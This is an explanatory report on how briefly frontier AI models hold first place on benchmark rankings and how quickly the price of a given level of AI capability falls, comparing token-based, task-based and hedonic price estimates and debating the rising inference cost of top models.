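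First place in a field can also change hands quickly. In June, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Anthropic's model had solved 88% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, against about 75% for GPT-5.5. Early in the year, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had solved less than 10% of them. Three months after the June article, OpenAI had the best score on the maths index, though the index combines several tests, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. No model since GPT-4 has kept the overall lead for much longer than three months.

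The lead was even more divided in July. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shared first place on Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Coding agents are models working inside software that lets them edit and run code. On CritPt, a set of physics research problems, GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of every Anthropic model. In tests of long office projects, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came second, behind Fable 5 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

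### Other rankings

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index doesn't always have the same leader as the ECI. Opus 4.6 took first place on the index in February 2026, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported, while the firm was still testing GPT-5.3 Codex. Some models lead only because their results were available before a rival's.

Fable 5 led this index from 9 June 2026. Opus 5 passed it in late July with 61 points, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5.1 a record 66 on 1 September. Fable 5 and Opus 5 each led for about six weeks, but Anthropic led throughout because it twice passed its own model, as OpenAI had often done on the ECI.

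Eight days later the firm had Fable 5.1 tied with GPT-6 Astra at 53. The fall from 66 to 53 presumably comes from a switch to harder tests, since the firm had moved from Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 4.0. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it ranked only second.

On 17 July, Artificial Analysis counted six companies with a model above 50 on its index, up from two in early June:

| Company | Best model | Score |
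|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 57 |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Grok 4.5 | 54 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 51 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 |

Four of the ten best models on the index had come out since 8 July. The crowding was new, because one or two companies at a time had held the top of the index for most of the period since late 2022. The count of six depends on the cutoff, and would fall to three with a cutoff of 55. Google isn't on the list, although it had led the ECI eight months earlier. Fable 5 stayed in first place, but its lead shrank from four points to one.

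LMArena's ranking, which is based on visitors' votes, changes even faster. An undated Aigazine article by Peter Smith describes LMArena's analysis of every model to reach first place since mid-2023. On average, a model stayed first for about 35 days. Most dropped out of the top five within five months and out of the top ten in about seven. OpenAI's o1 had fallen to 56th place and Claude 3 Opus to 139th.

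The comparable ECI figure is an average lead of 52 days since GPT-4, so LMArena's leaders lasted about a third less time. The LMArena figure is second-hand, and the report doesn't explain how LMArena treated GPT-4's long lead, which would raise the average considerably if it were included. Claude 3 Opus can still do everything it could do in 2024, and it has fallen to 139th place because developers have released so many models since.

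### Short leads and competition

A model's lead can be short even without competition, because its own developer may replace it. If only one company made frontier models and it released a better one every seven weeks, each model would lead for seven weeks, the same as the median that Epoch AI found. Parts of 2025 and 2026 were not far from this. OpenAI's numbered releases since GPT-5 have come 52 days apart on average, and the average lead is also 52 days.

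The time until a rival takes first place is a better guide. Since GPT-4 lost first place, rivals have needed 72, 194 and 216 days to pass OpenAI, and then at least 180 days up to Fable 5. OpenAI twice took first place back from Google, in 22 and 23 days. OpenAI therefore seems to have a persistent advantage that rivals can interrupt. Rivals still put pressure on it, as its hurried launch of GPT-5.2 after Gemini 3 showed. A company may also release its next model early because it expects a rival to pass the current one, so competition can shorten a model's lead even when the same company's next model replaces it.

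Competition for first place has been closer since June 2026, with Anthropic and OpenAI trading the lead. The gap between them and other developers depends on the date. In Epoch AI's June data, the best models from Google, Meta and xAI scored between 154 and 155, which put them 6 to 7 points behind the leaders, or five to six months at the recent rate of progress. By mid-July, Moonshot was 3 points behind first place on Artificial Analysis's index and xAI was 6 points behind.

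All these rankings also cover only models that companies have chosen to test in public. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use, and it restricts access to the Mythos models themselves. A company can therefore be well ahead of or well behind the rank of its best public model.

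## The falling price of a given level of performance

After a model loses first place, its level of performance is still useful, and other developers soon sell the same level for less. The fixed-capability price, which is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given score, tracks this decline. Regulators have reason to follow it because it shows how quickly an ability that only well-funded users could afford at first becomes affordable to almost anyone.

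For a score *s* on date *t*, the definition is

$$P(s,t) = \min \{\, \text{price}(m,t) : \text{score}(m) \geq s \,\}$$

where *m* runs over all the models on sale that day. Suppose three models score 60%, 80% and 90% on a test and cost $1, $2 and $10 to run. An 80% score then costs $2. So does a 70% score, because the $1 model falls short of it. Now someone releases a model that scores 85% for 50 cents. A user who needs 60% pays half as much as the day before, a user who needs 85% pays a twentieth, and a user who needs 90% still pays $10. All three are buying in the same market on the same day, and they would report very different price falls.

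Published estimates of how much the price falls each year range from 7% to a factor of 900. They differ mainly because some researchers measure the price of tokens and others the price of finished tasks, and because they compare different sets of models.

### The price per token of the cheapest model

The simplest estimates use developers' list prices per million tokens. Analysts blend the input and output prices, often counting three input tokens for each output token. A model that charges $2 for input and $10 for output then has a blended price of $4.

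The price of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents by October 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index 2025 Report, as quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. That is a 280-fold fall in 23 months, or about 19-fold a year.

In 2024 Guido Appenzeller of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that the cost of a model of equivalent performance falls about tenfold a year (cited in Zhu, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence*). In March 2025 Epoch AI found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year across six benchmarks and several levels of performance. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions, for example, fell 40-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold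 a year.

A price decline as fast as 900-fold a year needs some care to interpret. A tenfold price cut within four months amounts to 1,000-fold a year only if the same cut happens twice more. Epoch AI found that the fastest price declines it measured all occurred in the most recent year, and warned that they might not last.

Reasoning models caused a more basic problem. They do better the more one spends on running them, as Ben Cottier, who worked on the Epoch AI estimate, explained in the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. The extra money buys more tokens, so a per-token measure shows a higher score at the same price even when each answer has become far more expensive. Excluding reasoning models doesn't solve this, because every model that has raised the top ECI score since early 2025 has been a reasoning model.

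A model with a much lower price per token can be only slightly cheaper per task if it writes more tokens. *How much intelligence does a dollar actually buy?* (2026), a post on the personal blog The Brooks Review, compares nine models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 costs $15 per million tokens written, half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Kimi K3 writes about 48,000 tokens per task on Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with 26,000 for Sol, so a finished task costs 72 cents with Kimi K3 and 78 cents with Sol. These task costs are approximate because the post inferred both token counts from published totals and ignored the cost of tokens read.

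A model that writes long answers can still be cheap to use. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the most tokens in the comparison, about 78,000 per task, but was the cheapest by far at 2 cents per task because its price was only 28 cents per million tokens.

### The cost of a finished task

Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, avoided the problem by pricing answers instead of tokens. They used five benchmarks with results going back to 2023. Two test mathematics (a practice version of the American high-school competition AIME and the first three tiers of FrontierMath), two are puzzle tests (Chess Puzzles and Mystery Game Puzzles), and the fifth is GPQA Diamond, the science test. For each model, they counted the tokens it used on the questions and calculated what those tokens cost.

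Emberson and Roodman also simulated token budgets, which cap how many tokens a model may use on a question. A tighter budget lowers the cost, but the model gets fewer questions right. If a model can solve 60% of a test with 1,000 tokens per question and 75% with 10,000, someone who only needs 60% can pay about a tenth as much. For each score and date, they kept the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and budget.

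The price of a given score fell by an average of 47% a quarter, which leaves about 8% of the original price after a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08). This is the 13-fold annual fall in the report's headline. Roodman and Bye's (2026) summary of the work, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, gives annual falls of 7- to 10-fold for the puzzle tests and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

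Their main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. On 31 January 2025, the cheapest model that could reach it was an OpenAI model they call o3, at about 30 cents a question. (That is the release date of the smaller o3-mini; o3 itself came out in April.) In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less. The 75% is adjusted for guessing, so on a test with four options it means 81.25% correct answers, which is 25% for luck plus three-quarters of the rest.

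The price in this example fell much faster than average. It dropped 725-fold in 17 months, or about 100-fold a year. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, it would have dropped about 40-fold, to three-quarters of a cent. The actual final price, four hundredths of a cent, pays for 400 tokens at $1 per million, or 4,000 tokens at 10 cents per million. A price that low requires both cheap tokens and fairly short answers, and a measure based on token prices would capture only the cheaper tokens.

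Prices also fell at different times on different tests. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, the price of a given GPQA score dropped quickly, stalled and dropped again, while the price on the AIME practice test fell fairly steadily. On FrontierMath, the price barely moved between 2025 and 2026, then collapsed in mid-2026.

#### New levels get cheaper faster than old ones

The price of a performance level falls fastest when models have only just reached it. Averaged over the five benchmarks, it initially falls 66% a quarter, a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. If the decline slows evenly over those two years, the price drops about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second.

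The two rates are for new and old performance levels, not for 2024 and 2026, so Tom's Hardware misread the difference between them when it suggested that it might be a sign of AI progress slowing down. A level that models first reached in July 2026 should start again at a rate of something like 66%.

Roodman and Bye's suggested explanation is that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up, which fits the short leads of recent models. But they did not test the idea, and the slowing appears in only three of the five benchmarks, according to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware. There may be a simpler explanation. The data begin in 2023, so the only levels with a two-year price history are the easy ones that models had reached by about mid-2024. Their prices may be falling slowly because the levels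 are old, or because the price of an easy answer has little room left to fall.

#### What the 13-fold figure leaves out

Emberson and Roodman acknowledge that developers may train models specifically for well-known tests, which would make a cheap model look more capable than it is. Their data show some sign of this, as Tom's Hardware reported that prices fell more slowly on the tests with randomized elements, which are harder to train for. If those tests measure capability more accurately, the underlying rate is probably nearer to 10-fold than 13-fold.

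The figure also applies only to a customer who switches to the cheapest adequate model every time a new one appears. Real customers switch less often because switching takes work, so they save less.

In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr asked how much of the fall comes from AI companies selling at a loss with investors' money. Some of it may, but a steady subsidy can't make prices fall. If developers had always charged half of what their models cost to run, prices would still have followed costs. For subsidies alone to explain a 13-fold fall in one year, developers would have to go from charging the full cost to charging a thirteenth of it, and then a 169th the year after if prices kept falling at that rate.

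The other reader, who posts as Mira, pointed out that a company using AI also pays for retries, checking, and the person who approves the result. This objection is harder to answer. If a task takes $1 of model time and $4 of a person's time to check, a 13-fold (92%) fall in the price of model time cuts the total cost by 18%, from $5 to about $4.08.

Some researchers count part of that extra cost. Gundlach and colleagues cite work by Erol and colleagues on the "cost-of-pass", the expected cost of getting one correct answer, including the failed attempts. Measured the same way on two mathematics tests, it fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500 but only 3.23-fold a year on the 2024 AIME, so the choice of test alone can change the yearly rate by a factor of more than seven.

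The software company CatalystNeuro estimated a faster fall in price than Emberson and Roodman did. Its *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, from August 2026, used Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task. It found that a given level of performance cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year before, and that the fall was getting faster. A thirtyfold fall lies between Epoch AI's rates for new and old levels, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

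### Electricity, batteries, computing and DNA sequencing

Epoch AI claims that no other transformative technology has become cheaper so fast. It bases this on a comparison with four price series, which Pplware lists. The last column is calculated from the yearly rates.

| Technology | Period | Times cheaper each year | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, cost of a given score | 2023–2026 | 13 | about 3 months |
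| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84 | about 14 months |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51 | about 20 months |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16 | about 5 years |
| Household electricity in the US | 1892–1973 | 1.05 | about 14 years |

Roodman and Bye write that AI is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing, meaning that its price halves about four times as often. By the same measure, AI is getting cheaper 6 times faster than computing, 18 times faster than batteries and 54 times faster than electricity.

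Emberson and Roodman admit a weakness in the comparison with electricity. A kilowatt-hour was the same thing in 1973 as in 1892, and people paid the recorded price for it. The "price of thought" covers a changing mixture of services, and it is the price a perfectly informed buyer could have paid for a certain test score. Developers can also train models specifically to do well on a test.

The AI figure also covers only three years, while the others cover between 24 and 81, and any technology's price falls faster in its best three years than on average. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the electricity series stops in 1973 and the computing series in 2001. Roodman and Bye say that AI prices have fallen at this rate for five years, since the full release of GPT-3 in November 2021, but they describe the evidence for the first part of that period as coarser.

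None of this comes close to closing the gap. Even for two-year-old performance levels, prices fall 4.7-fold a year, which is two and a half times faster than for DNA sequencing in the sense used above.

### Price indexes for the whole market

The lowest price for reaching a given score is only one of thousands of prices. To measure whether AI services in general are getting cheaper, a statistics agency needs an average over the whole market, including models that are poor value. Agencies have two standard ways to calculate this average, and the results can be very different.

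A **matched-model index** follows each product's own price from one month to the next and averages the changes. A **hedonic index** estimates how much buyers pay for quality and then asks how prices have changed for a product of constant quality. Suppose a market has two models in the first year, and a third joins in the second:

| Model | Capability | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
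| A | 1 | $2 | $2 |
| B | 2 | $8 | $8 |
| C | 3 | not yet on sale | $4 |

The matched-model index shows no change, even though a buyer can now get a better model than B for half the price. A and B cost the same as before, and C doesn't count until it has two prices to compare.

The hedonic index does count C. It fits a regression to all five prices:

$$\log(\text{price}) = \alpha + \beta \times \text{capability} + \delta_{\text{year}}$$

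Here β is the extra price that goes with one more unit of capability, and the change in δ between the two years is the price change at constant capability. In this example, each extra unit of capability goes with a price about 74% higher. The geometric mean price is $4 in both years, but average capability rises from 1.5 to 2. That half unit goes with a price about 32% higher, so buyers in year 2 pay $4 for capability that would have cost $5.28 at year-1 prices, and the index falls by 24%.

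The fixed-capability price of level 2 falls by 50%, from $8 to $4. It falls further than the hedonic index because the old, overpriced model B no longer affects it. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, applied both kinds of index to the real market. He collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's web pages. He measured quality using 4,605 benchmark scores and a method closely related to the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and his scale ranks models in much the same order as that index.

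He reports changes in natural logarithms, where a fall of *x* leaves a fraction *e*⁻ˣ of the price. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year, or 7%, and his main hedonic index fell by 0.51 a year, or about 40%. The 95% interval for the hedonic index's yearly fall is 10% to 59%.

As in the three-model example, all of the fall in quality-adjusted price came from better models. The average posted price on the market rose by about 7% a year. Developers rarely cut the price of an existing model, and instead release a better one at a similar price. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026, but the median model in Zhu's data cost the same in August as in July.

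The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini first appeared in the data, and September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano did. Without September's new models, there is no fall that month.

From January to July 2026 the index rose by 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28, so a modest fall is still possible. Flagship releases were more frequent in those months than ever before, but by this measure they did not make capability cheaper.

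The OECD found a faster fall in an earlier period. Its quality-adjusted price index, which also covers other kinds of AI model, fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, equivalent to 59% a year (0.88 in logs).

#### How contaminated benchmarks change the rate

A hedonic index depends on how well it measures quality, and Zhu spent much of his paper checking this. His capability scale uses ten older benchmarks to link models from different years. Of the nine he could test, six showed signs that newer models scored higher than their general ability would predict. This could be because developers trained on the questions, but models from different years differ in other ways too.

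He then recalculated everything without those six. He also tried three ways of handling the uncertainty in each model's capability score, because the statistical literature doesn't settle which is right for these data. The table gives the annual log fall, with the percentage in brackets.

| How capability enters the index | All ten anchors | Without the six suspect anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the plausible range (his choice in advance) | 0.51 (40%) | 0.34 (29%) |
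| Estimates shrunk towards the average for their release period | 0.75 (53%) | 0.35 (30%) |
| Best estimates, treated as exact | 0.89 (59%) | 0.38 (32%) |

Without the suspect benchmarks, all three methods give figures of about 30% a year, but only the last figure is clearly different from zero.

Removing the benchmarks hardly changed the order of the models, and the old and new rankings have a correlation of 0.998. The prices moved because a hedonic index also depends on the distances between models. On the new scale, an extra unit of capability goes with a much smaller difference in price, about half as large when Zhu treats the estimates as exact. The models on sale improved by about the same amount on both scales, so that improvement is worth about half as much on the new one. Checking only whether a capability index ranks models sensibly would miss this change.

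### What a $1 task costs a year later

Under each estimate, a task that costs $1 today would cost the amount shown below a year later. The amounts based on per-token estimates assume that the task still needs the same number of tokens.

| Estimate | What it follows | Price after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched-model index | the same models, per token | 93 cents |
| Zhu, hedonic index | the whole market at constant capability, per token | 60 cents (41 to 71 across his versions) |
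| Andreessen Horowitz | the cheapest adequate model, per token | 10 cents |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | the cheapest adequate model, per token | 11 cents to 0.1 cents |
| Emberson and Roodman | the cheapest adequate model and budget, per task | 8 cents |
| CatalystNeuro | the cheapest adequate model, per task | 3 cents |

A company that keeps using the same model can expect to pay 93 cents, while one that always switches to the best deal may pay 8 cents, so both figures can be correct.

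This doesn't explain the whole gap between Zhu and Epoch AI, though. Zhu also calculated the lowest price per token in his own data. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, it fell by 0.46 a year in logs, or 37%. Above the top quartile, it fell by 0.84, or 57%. The faster fall at the higher level fits Epoch AI's finding that newer levels get cheaper faster. But Epoch AI's 13-fold fall is about 2.5 in logs, three times Zhu's higher figure.

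The token budgets probably explain part of the difference. When a new model needs fewer tokens to reach the same score, the cost of the task falls but the price per token doesn't. The dates may explain another part. Emberson and Roodman's data include 2023 and 2024, and some of their largest falls came in the middle of 2026. Zhu's main index stops in July 2026, the month OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna, and models sometimes appear in his data only the month after their release. Adding August speeds up the fall to 0.73 a year, which was the main figure in an earlier version of his paper. He now reports it only as a side check, because his August prices came from different web pages.

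The measured fall in price also depends on how much weight popular models get. Zhu's main index weights obscure and popular models equally, but he had 2025 usage data from the marketplace OpenRouter for 56 models. On a somewhat different version of the hedonic index, their quality-adjusted price fell by 1.94 a year in logs (7-fold) when he counted them equally and by 3.07 (22-fold) when he weighted them by tokens used. Epoch AI's 13-fold figure lies between the two. The sample is small and covers one marketplace in one year, but it suggests that a market average can fall about as fast as the cheapest price when the average covers mainly the models that people choose.

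Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task but concluded that his data can't test Emberson and Roodman's result. Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens each model needs per task only once, in July or August 2026, so he had to apply those counts to every earlier month. As a result, two-thirds of his per-task observations use a token count from a later date. His data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Emberson and Roodman's data.

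Zhu's three versions of the per-task index rose by 0.31 a year in logs, rose by 0.79 and fell by 0.48, and all three are compatible with no change. Even the fastest fall that their intervals allow, about 1.5 a year, is much slower than Epoch AI's 2.5. But the index leaves out most of the cheapest models, so it can't show how fast the cheapest price fell. Zhu recommends that future indexes count the tokens per task every month.

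## Why old capabilities get cheaper while the newest models cost more to run

The price of a given level of performance falls quickly, but someone who always wants the best model will probably pay more each year. The March 2026 version of *The Price of Progress*, by Hans Gundlach and three colleagues at MIT, estimates from the same data that each year the price of a given score falls 5- to 10-fold, while the cost of running the best model rises 3- to 18-fold.

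### What makes the same answer cheaper

For every token a model writes, the chips have to fetch its weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. The price of an answer is therefore roughly a product of four things:

$$\text{price} = \text{tokens} \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{cost per parameter} \times \text{markup}$$

Active parameters are the weights used to produce a token, and the cost per parameter is the cost of using one of them once. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues split the cost of a token this way in *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, an earlier write-up of the same research. Because the four terms multiply, halving each one makes an answer 16 times cheaper.

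Better chips and better software for running the model both lower the cost per parameter. In one software technique, speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than having the large model write them one by one. Other techniques store intermediate results that the chips would otherwise recompute for each token, or process many users' requests together.

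In July 2026, OpenAI reported gains of this kind from using GPT-5.6 Sol to improve the software that runs GPT-5.6. According to the OpenAI post that Willison (2026) quotes, Sol found calculations that the chips could do in advance, skip or run in parallel, which reduced the chips' idle time. The changes cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20%, according to ITWeb's *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war*.

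Developers can also reduce the number of parameters a model uses for each token. One way is distillation, in which the developer trains a smaller model to imitate many worked solutions generated by a strong model. Another is a mixture of experts, a design that divides a model into parts and uses only a few of them for each token.

Shorter reasoning saves money even when each token costs more. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. Jean-Stanislas Denain calculated in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that GPT-5.2 on its low setting needed about 5 million for roughly the same score eight months later. Total cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much.

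The markup is the hardest part to see from outside, because companies rarely publish what their models cost to run. On 30 July 2026, three weeks after launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the smallest version, by 80% and that of the mid-sized Terra by 20%, but left Sol's unchanged, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*. OpenAI attributed the cuts to greater efficiency, but a 20% saving only brings a $1 price down to 80 cents, and Luna's price fell to 20 cents. The remaining fourfold cut came from other savings, a lower profit margin or both, and OpenAI didn't say how much each contributed. Cheaper Chinese open-weight models had been putting pressure on its prices, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

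OpenAI also said that Luna could do for about 6 cents what cost $1 with the leading models a year earlier. The same task would have cost 30 cents at Luna's launch price, so a single price cut accounts for a fivefold drop within the 17-fold fall.

### How much each cause contributes

*The Price of Progress* estimates these shares from prices between April 2024 and November 2025. Gundlach and his colleagues calculated the cost of running each model on a test by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest listed price. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, then estimated how fast the cost fell at a constant score.

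Gundlach and his colleagues repeated the calculation with open-weight models alone. Any company can host these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. If prices fall faster across all models than across open ones, the difference is a rough measure of shrinking margins. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which they assume is 30% a year for the same performance. The remainder is algorithmic progress in a broad sense, including smaller models, distillation, better software and shorter answers.

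| Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | GPQA Diamond | AIME practice test |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Share from thinner margins (first row ÷ second) | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Share from cheaper chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Share left for algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The two tests give similar estimates for algorithms and chips, and nearly all of the difference between them comes from margins. But the estimates are imprecise. The 90% range for open models runs from 2.2- to 9.6-fold on GPQA Diamond and from 1.9- to 11.3-fold on the AIME test. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, the range for all models is so wide that the price may not have fallen at all.

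The threefold figure also describes only the models that cost the least for their score. Across all the open models in the data, the cost of reaching a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, a smaller drop than cheaper chips alone should have produced. Gundlach and his colleagues suggest that many developers had other goals, such as speed or ability in other fields.

The method could overstate the algorithms' share for two reasons. First, companies that host open models may charge more than their costs, as a reader of the earlier write-up pointed out, and the method would count any fall in those markups as technical progress. Second, chips may have improved more than their arithmetic speed suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first measure accounts for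 memory and communication between chips, which matter a lot when running large models. These figures are totals, not prices, and cover a later period, but they suggest that a measure based on arithmetic alone misses part of what new chips contribute.

### Why the best model costs more to run

The 3- to 18-fold rise is in the cost of running whichever model scores highest on a test. Each new top model tends to be larger or to reason for longer than the last. In an example from Gundlach and his colleagues, the price of inference falls tenfold but the next small improvement takes 100 times as much inference, so the new best model costs ten times as much to run as the old one.

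The same price list can therefore lead to lower or higher bills. A company that runs 1,000 jobs a month, each reading 100,000 tokens and writing 20,000, would have paid $550 a month for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, when it cost $2.50 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. The prices for GPT-5.4 and for Luna after the cut come from Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*, and those for Sol from Artificial Analysis (2026).

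| What the company does by August 2026 | Price per million tokens (read / written) | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the same jobs and moves them to GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $44 |
| Moves the same jobs to GPT-5.6 Sol, the top version | $5 / $30 | $1,100 |
| Moves to Sol and takes on harder jobs that use five times the tokens | $5 / $30 | $5,500 |

The first row holds only if Luna does the jobs well enough. OpenAI compared Luna with the leading models of mid-2025, so it might not match GPT-5.4 on everything. If Luna needed twice as many tokens, the bill would still be only $88.

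Some benchmark gains come from spending more on each test. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and his colleagues found that the odds of a correct answer rose about 3.7-fold a year among the best-value models, but only twofold at a constant cost per test. A model that starts at 50% would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. Spending mattered much less on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach and his colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems with checkable answers, raised scores on those two benchmarks without making each answer much more expensive.

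The most extreme case is the o3 preview that OpenAI tested on the ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024. It made 1,024 separate attempts at each puzzle and gave the most common answer, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explained in the interview *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*. *The Price of Progress* puts the cost at about $3,000 a puzzle, though Ord put it in the tens of thousands of dollars. He thought a person would solve one for less than $5.

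The 3- to 18-fold range is also uncertain, because the data include only five to seven record-setting models per test. The newest model isn't always more expensive. According to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 on many tasks and costs less than Opus 5.

### Ord's argument that longer reasoning leaves a lasting cost

A developer pays for training once. If it spends $100 million on training and sells a billion answers, training adds 10 cents to the cost of each. With ten billion answers, it adds only 1 cent. Inference costs don't shrink this way, because every answer requires its own computation. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) argues that AI progress is shifting from training costs to inference costs.

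Ord's evidence starts with a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. The chart shows scores on the AIME, a math exam, rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used for each answer. The horizontal axes have no numbers, but Ord worked out that both cover a 100-fold increase. Using 100 times as much compute for each answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

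Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as three times the reasoning per answer. Later models seem to fit this rule, since o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed roughly three times as many tokens to match o3's performance.

Scaling up reinforcement learning took little extra compute while it was a small share of training. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase between o1 and o3 added only about 9% to total training compute. But by July 2025 xAI was apparently using as much compute for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training, the initial training on ordinary text. From that point, ten times more reinforcement learning makes the whole training run 5.5 times larger, since the total goes from 1 + 1 to 1 + 10. Ord concludes that most further gains from this method will have to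 come from longer reasoning. The first reasoning models already used chains of thought about 30 times longer than those of earlier models, and customers pay for that length with every answer.

Denain accepted much of this in his reply for Epoch AI in February 2026. He agreed that reinforcement learning unlocks harder tasks largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, and that those outputs are expensive at first, but he disagreed that they stay expensive. Ord compared the costs of models that were the best available when they came out, which leaves out the cheaper models that reach the same level later. Denain estimates very roughly that the cost of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At those rates, if copying the web interface of a complex economic model cost $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, the same job would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year later and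 $500 to $2,000 after two years.

He also thinks the estimate of 10,000 times is shaky, because Ord had to read slopes off a few points on an unlabelled chart. Better methods can change the slope too. Denain cites a study in which one reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as fast with extra compute as another, though at a much smaller scale than o1.

At Denain's rates, a 30-fold increase in the cost of an answer would disappear in about 18 to 25 months. The cost of solving a $3,000 puzzle would take roughly three to four years to fall to the $5 that a person might charge. Ord is right about the cost of a capability when it first appears, and Denain is probably right about how that cost falls afterwards. Whether the initial cost or the later decline matters more depends on the user. A hospital that wants to summarize records can wait for the price to fall, but a company whose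 competitors use the best model has to keep paying for the newest one.

Denain's caveats weaken his reply a little. Below some size, models are probably too small to work well as general agents, however well developers distil them. Heavily distilled models also seem to fail more easily on unfamiliar tasks and to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Some of the measured fall in cost may therefore reflect models that match an older one on benchmarks but are worse at real work.

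Longer reasoning also doesn't let older models do everything newer ones can. METR (2026) notes that if new models were only more efficient, an older model could match them by spending more. It cites a study by McFadyen and colleagues, who found that most of the gains between generations came from completing more tasks, and completing them more reliably, rather than from efficiency. When only the newest model can do a task, there is no earlier price to compare with.

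### Costs compared with human wages

An expensive model can still be worth using if a person would cost more. Denain credits Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research with pointing out that this comparison matters even when initial costs are high. It also matters for METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes about half the time. If the horizon grows only because companies spend more on each attempt, models may become able to do long tasks without becoming a sensible way to do them.

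In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a METR chart of cost against task length to estimate models' hourly costs, dividing what a model costs on a task by the hours the task would take a person. At their cheapest, Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour and o3 cost $40, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Hourly costs rose steeply as tasks approached the limit of what each model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half.

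These are costs per attempt, and half of the attempts fail on tasks at a model's time horizon. If a user can tell which attempts failed and retries them, successful work on GPT-5's two-hour tasks costs about $240 an hour, twice the engineer's rate. Ord called his evidence that hourly costs were rising "moderate". The chart covered few models, and METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates that may have been several times too high.

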